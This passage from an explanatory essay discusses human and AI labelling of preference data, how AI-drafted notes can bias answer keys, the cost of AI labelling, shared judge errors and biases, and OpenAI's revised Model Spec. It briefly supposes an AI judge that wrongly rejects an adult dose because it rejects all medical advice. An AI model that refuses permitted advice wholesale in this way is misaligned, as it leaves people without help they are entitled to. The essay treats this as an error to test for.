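Disagreement may also be concentrated in certain rules. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, AI judges applied an adapted version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models to 5,000 real conversations. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. Rewriting could sensibly start with those 20 rules, although some may leave room for judgement however they are worded.

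### People, AI models and the two together

A developer can also have people and AI models work on the same labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared several ways of checking public preference data before training a reward model on it. They judged each method by the reward model's average score on standard tests.

In one experiment, having AI models check the data added only 0.1 points, which could be due to chance, while human checking added 2.3 points. Showing the models similar examples that people had already labelled improved on AI checking alone by 0.9 points.

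A second experiment varied the help that people received. The reward model started with a score of 71.0:

| What the human raters had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes and a short guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a detailed procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

People with tools and AI help did much better than people without them. The gain from unaided people was too small to show that they helped at all, because the three sets of data could differ by up to 0.6 points in quality. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of AI assistants from that of search engines or the detailed procedure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI models they used may have been too weak to check the data well alone, so newer models could do better.

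The combination also let the researchers work on a scale that people could not have managed alone. They collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million, with AI doing nearly all the checking. When they added back some of the discarded pairs with the labels reversed, their best reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

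### When AI helps to write the answer key

A more direct comparison would measure how often people, AI models and the two together match verified labels. But the human-verified labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* can't serve as an independent standard for judging AI models, because raters worked from notes that an AI model had drafted and could consult AI assistants. Raters had to make the final decisions themselves, but AI suggestions could still have influenced them.

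Suppose an AI model is right about 80% of preference pairs and an unaided person is right about 90%, with independent errors. The two would agree on 74% of pairs:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

If the person instead copies the model's answer on half the pairs, agreement rises to 87%:

0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.74 = 0.87

The model now seems to be right 87% of the time, although its real accuracy is still 80%. The answer key's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%.

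If an AI assistant misses clause 3, it could put the wrong response into the answer key, and another AI model that makes the same mistake would then be marked correct.

To avoid this, the guideline's writers could label a test set before seeing any AI output. They could still use AI to look for mistakes afterwards, provided they kept their original labels and recorded the reason for each change.

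### Cheap labels and shared mistakes

AI labelling is inexpensive even when a model checks every rule separately. Liao and colleagues spent $985 on commercial models and got at least 285,000 verdicts on single rules. At that price, checking both responses in a preference pair against all 57 rules would cost less than 40 cents. Schaekermann and colleagues' group discussions cost at least $1.80 for each disputed text. A real guideline with long clauses would cost more to check with a model, because the model would have more to read.

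Low cost also makes guidelines easier to update. At the same rate, a developer who rewrites a clause can have a model relabel 10,000 pairs under the new version for less than $4,000. Some Facebook moderators kept following an old ruling because it appeared at the top of a feed, which a model will not do.

Replacing the model can change the labels even if the guideline stays the same. If Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had relied on o3 alone and then switched to Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of responses with reported problems would have risen from about 36% to 48%. Developers would need to relabel a fixed set of test items whenever they changed models.

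The greater danger is that a single model can make the same mistake throughout the data. In the earlier calculation, when 60% of raters missed clause 3, the reward model slightly preferred the packet dose for infants. If one AI model labelled all the data and always missed clause 3, every infant pair would have the wrong label. The reward model would learn a much stronger preference for the packet dose, and agreement scores would not reveal the error because they would be perfect.

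Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *FairJudge* lists biases common in AI judges, including sensitivity to a response's position, length and format, and to which model wrote it. A judge's separate scores for two responses can also contradict its choice when it compares them directly. Human raters share some of these biases, so agreement between people and AI does not prove that a label is correct.

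Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that AI judges sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might correctly reject the infant dose only because it rejects all medical advice, and then wrongly reject the packet dose for an adult. Testing both cases would expose the misreading.

A model that always misses clause 3 is easier to catch than a rater who misses it now and then, because testing the model on a few dozen infant pairs labelled by the guideline's writers would quickly reveal the mistake. The developer could then clarify the clause or have the model check it separately, as OpenAI did with short statements in its work on rule-based rewards. As with human raters, each separate check would have to include the clause's exceptions.

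### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

Developers can also reduce the number of detailed rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

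OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company argues that style should depend on each user's language, culture and preferences. It kept some firmer requirements, such as approaching questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular viewpoint, and added guidance on context and human oversight.

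In Kaplow's terms, the change replaces some rules with standards. That is reasonable for style, where no single rule suits everyone and mistakes usually do little harm, but it would be much riskier for infant doses. Rules about style also produced many of the largest shifts in Liao and colleagues' experiment, so removing them might make AI judges more consistent, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the change. The experiment used the September 2025 version, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of the new one.

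OpenAI's raters may still work from much more detailed instructions than the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version of the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Pradhan and colleagues' experiment with dog pictures supports this criticism, since rulings on ambiguous cases helped raters much more than randomly chosen examples did.
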